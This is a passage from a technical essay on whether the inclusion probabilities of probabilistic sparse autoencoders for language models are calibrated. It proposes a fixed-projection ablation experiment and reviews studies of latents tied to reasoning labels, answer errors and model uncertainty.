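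**The probability measures ambiguity that also affects later layers.** The ambiguity comes from interference between overlapping feature directions, and later layers read the same directions as the SAE. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, when two atoms overlap without being parallel, no function of a single projection can give the exact inclusion probability. Their proof covers SAE encoders, but a simple neuron in the next layer also applies a function to a single projection, so it has the same limitation.

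How much ambiguity remains depends on how the later layers read the activation. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse features stored in one dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while for a ReLU decoder the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer. An SAE's noise variance measures neither of these unexplained shares. As the SynthSAEBench example showed, a readout limited to one projection can leave it ambiguous whether a feature is active even where the exact posterior is certain. An inclusion probability would match the ambiguity in later layers only if the noise and inference behind it resembled those of the later layers.

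**The probability may track uncertainty that the network itself represents.** In "She walked to the bank", "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. The network might write both features into the activation at partial strength, which would make the uncertainty part of its own computation. The abstract of the Probabilistic TopK paper mentions "the confidence of feature presence", but doesn't specify whether this confidence belongs to the network or the SAE.

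Even if a network stored its confidence in a feature as the strength at which it writes that feature, the inclusion probability wouldn't equal that confidence. At 36% confidence, the network would write the feature at a strength of 0.36. With a prior of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.1, the on-off model then gives an inclusion probability of 0.0025. The network's confidence would have to reach 96% before the inclusion probability reached one half. A graded belief like this is easier to read from the latent's size.

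### Three targets for calibration

To call a probability calibrated, one has to say which event it predicts.

| Target | What a probability of 0.8 should mean |
|---|---|
| True generating factor | The factor contributed to 80% of such activations |
| Human-labelled concept | People would apply the label to 80% of such inputs |
| Causally used feature | The network uses the feature on 80% of such inputs |

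For a language model, the nearest substitute for a known generating factor is a human label, and probing tests whether latents carry information about it. Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, using a logistic classifier on a single latent. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND's average accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. As with the S3C image classifier, this accuracy doesn't show that the inclusion probabilities are calibrated.

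A latent's label may itself be wrong. Ma and colleagues selected latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, the method earlier studies had used to find "reasoning features". They then took a few of the tokens most associated with each latent's activation and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated 45–90% of the latents. For the remaining latents they examined, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the latent. No latent passed all the tests. A probability of 0.8 that such a latent is active might be accurate as a probability that the word "wait" is present, but far off as a probability that the text contains reasoning.

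Causal claims require an intervention. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. BeFOND's result is good evidence that its latents can control separate attributes, but RAVEL doesn't test the probability that a latent is on.

Steering has the same limitation. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents using the tags that people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Forcing these latents to high values made the model write about the labelled topics. This worked nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting. It shows that the network responds when these directions are pushed hard on every token, but not whether the network was using the feature on an ordinary input where the inclusion probability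 was 0.8.

### A test with the magnitude held fixed

A direct test of causal calibration would compare inputs on which a latent has the same projection but different inclusion probabilities. Overlapping atoms produce such inputs. With the earlier pair of atoms, which have an overlap of 0.9, the first latent has an inclusion probability of 0.57 when the activation is 0.9 times the first atom. When the activation equals the second atom, its projection on the first atom is still 0.9, but the first latent's probability falls to 0.25 because the second latent fits the activation better.

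The experiment would have four steps:

1. For one latent, collect inputs whose projections fall in a narrow band but whose inclusion probabilities vary widely.
2. Subtract the same multiple of the atom from every activation. Subtracting the latent's expected value instead would make larger edits where the probability is higher, so the effect could grow with the probability for that reason alone.
3. Measure the change in a behaviour chosen in advance, such as the probability that the next word is French.
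4. Repeat with control edits of the same length, along atoms of latents that are active equally often.

If the probability is calibrated for causal use, the average effect of the edit should rise linearly with it. For example, if the edit changes the output by 0.5 nats when the network is using the feature and by 0.1 nats when it isn't, the average effect should be 0.18 nats at a probability of 0.2 and 0.42 nats at a probability of 0.8. If the probability measures only the autoencoder's misfit, the effect should not depend on it once the projection is fixed.

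The spread of the effects across inputs also helps show where the uncertainty lies. At a probability of one half, the edit might have its full effect on half of the inputs and almost none on the rest. That would suggest that the network represented the feature as clearly present or absent on each input, and only the SAE was uncertain. An intermediate effect on every input would suggest that later layers also treat the evidence as partial. Varying the text could show whether the intermediate effect comes from overlap or from a graded belief. The probability should follow how ambiguous the sentence is if the cause is a graded belief, whereas overlap should make it change when a similar feature becomes active, even if the sentence is clear.

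Ablation effects need careful interpretation because latents interact. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the separate effects of latents predict their joint effect on a multiple-choice benchmark. Adding up the separate effects left an estimated residual of 0.64, which fell to 0.39 when the prediction included interactions between pairs. In the proposed experiment, inputs with a low probability would often have a competing latent active, and that competitor alone could change the effect of the edit. Comparing inputs with the same competitor at different strengths would reduce this problem.

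Ablating a latent can also do damage that has little to do with its supposed meaning. Delisle and Tan found that several latents often reconstruct the dominant direction together while their other components cancel out, so removing one latent breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole contribution. The latents with the largest effects were often the least reproducible across seeds.

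The choice of control edits also matters. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee found SAE errors more harmful than random changes of the same length. Two later studies found no such gap when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations.

A linear probe should be the baseline. One could train a logistic probe on labels for the same concept, without correcting for class imbalance, and recalibrate both the probe and the inclusion probability on the same held-out data. Exact inference can account for a competing feature on each input, which the probe can't do because it uses a single projection. If the inclusion probability still predicted ablation effects no better than the probe did, there would be little practical reason to compute a posterior for concepts that people can label.

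### Latents that predict errors without controlling them

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, come close to this experiment. They used SAE latents to predict whether Gemma 3 would answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, with an AUC of 0.715. They then discarded latents that strongly tracked the prompt format, the answer letters, the order of the options or the topic, and edited 55 of the remaining latents one at a time.

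Edits on the question or answer-option tokens changed the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for edits to randomly chosen active latents. They corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the random latents. But on the last token of the prompt, the random latents had the larger effect. The direction of the effects was also unstable across prompt formats and answer orders.

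The random latents did not exactly match the selected ones in activation frequency or edit size. After adjustment for edit size and context, the selected latents had a clear advantage only on the answer options. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested latents chosen by an earlier method, which were typically active on 58% of inputs, compared with about 0.13% for their own. These latents moved the margin by 1.76 but didn't correct significantly more errors, so a large effect on the output isn't enough to identify the cause of a mistake. The study used hard codes, so it doesn't test whether inclusion probabilities predict causal effects.

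### Latents that encode the network's own uncertainty

A latent can encode the network's uncertainty about its answer even when there is no doubt that the latent is active. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and whether it was confident. They measured confidence by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answers, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

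In Llama, switching off a single latent linked only to uncertainty lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Patel and colleagues tested 137 latents linked only to wrong answers. These were reliably more active when the model was wrong, but 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when switched off. However, only 7.5% of the latents in this category stayed in it under a looser definition of confidence.

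Switching off 55 latents linked to both uncertainty and error raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. With four possible answers, an average entropy that low means the model gave its top answer an average probability of at least 85%. It was right only 63% of the time, so the intervention left it badly overconfident. Changing a latent that tracks uncertainty can change the model's confidence without making that confidence more accurate.

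*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanism for one such signal in Gemma 2 2B. Near the end of the network, some latents represent directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores for the next token. But the network rescales each activation by its overall size before it computes those scores. A large value along one of these directions therefore shrinks the rest of the activation and brings the scores closer together. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher one gets a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers this to 0.73.

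The combined activation of one pair of these latents correlated strongly with the entropy of the network's predictions. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but by much less when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed. Many of these latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, so a prior under which every latent is rarely active describes them poorly.

A correlation between inclusion probabilities and the network's output entropy would not show that the probabilities measure the network's own uncertainty. A latent that raises the entropy could have an inclusion probability near 1 on the inputs where that entropy is highest. A "French" latent could have an inclusion probability of one half on an input where the network assigns almost all its probability to one next word.
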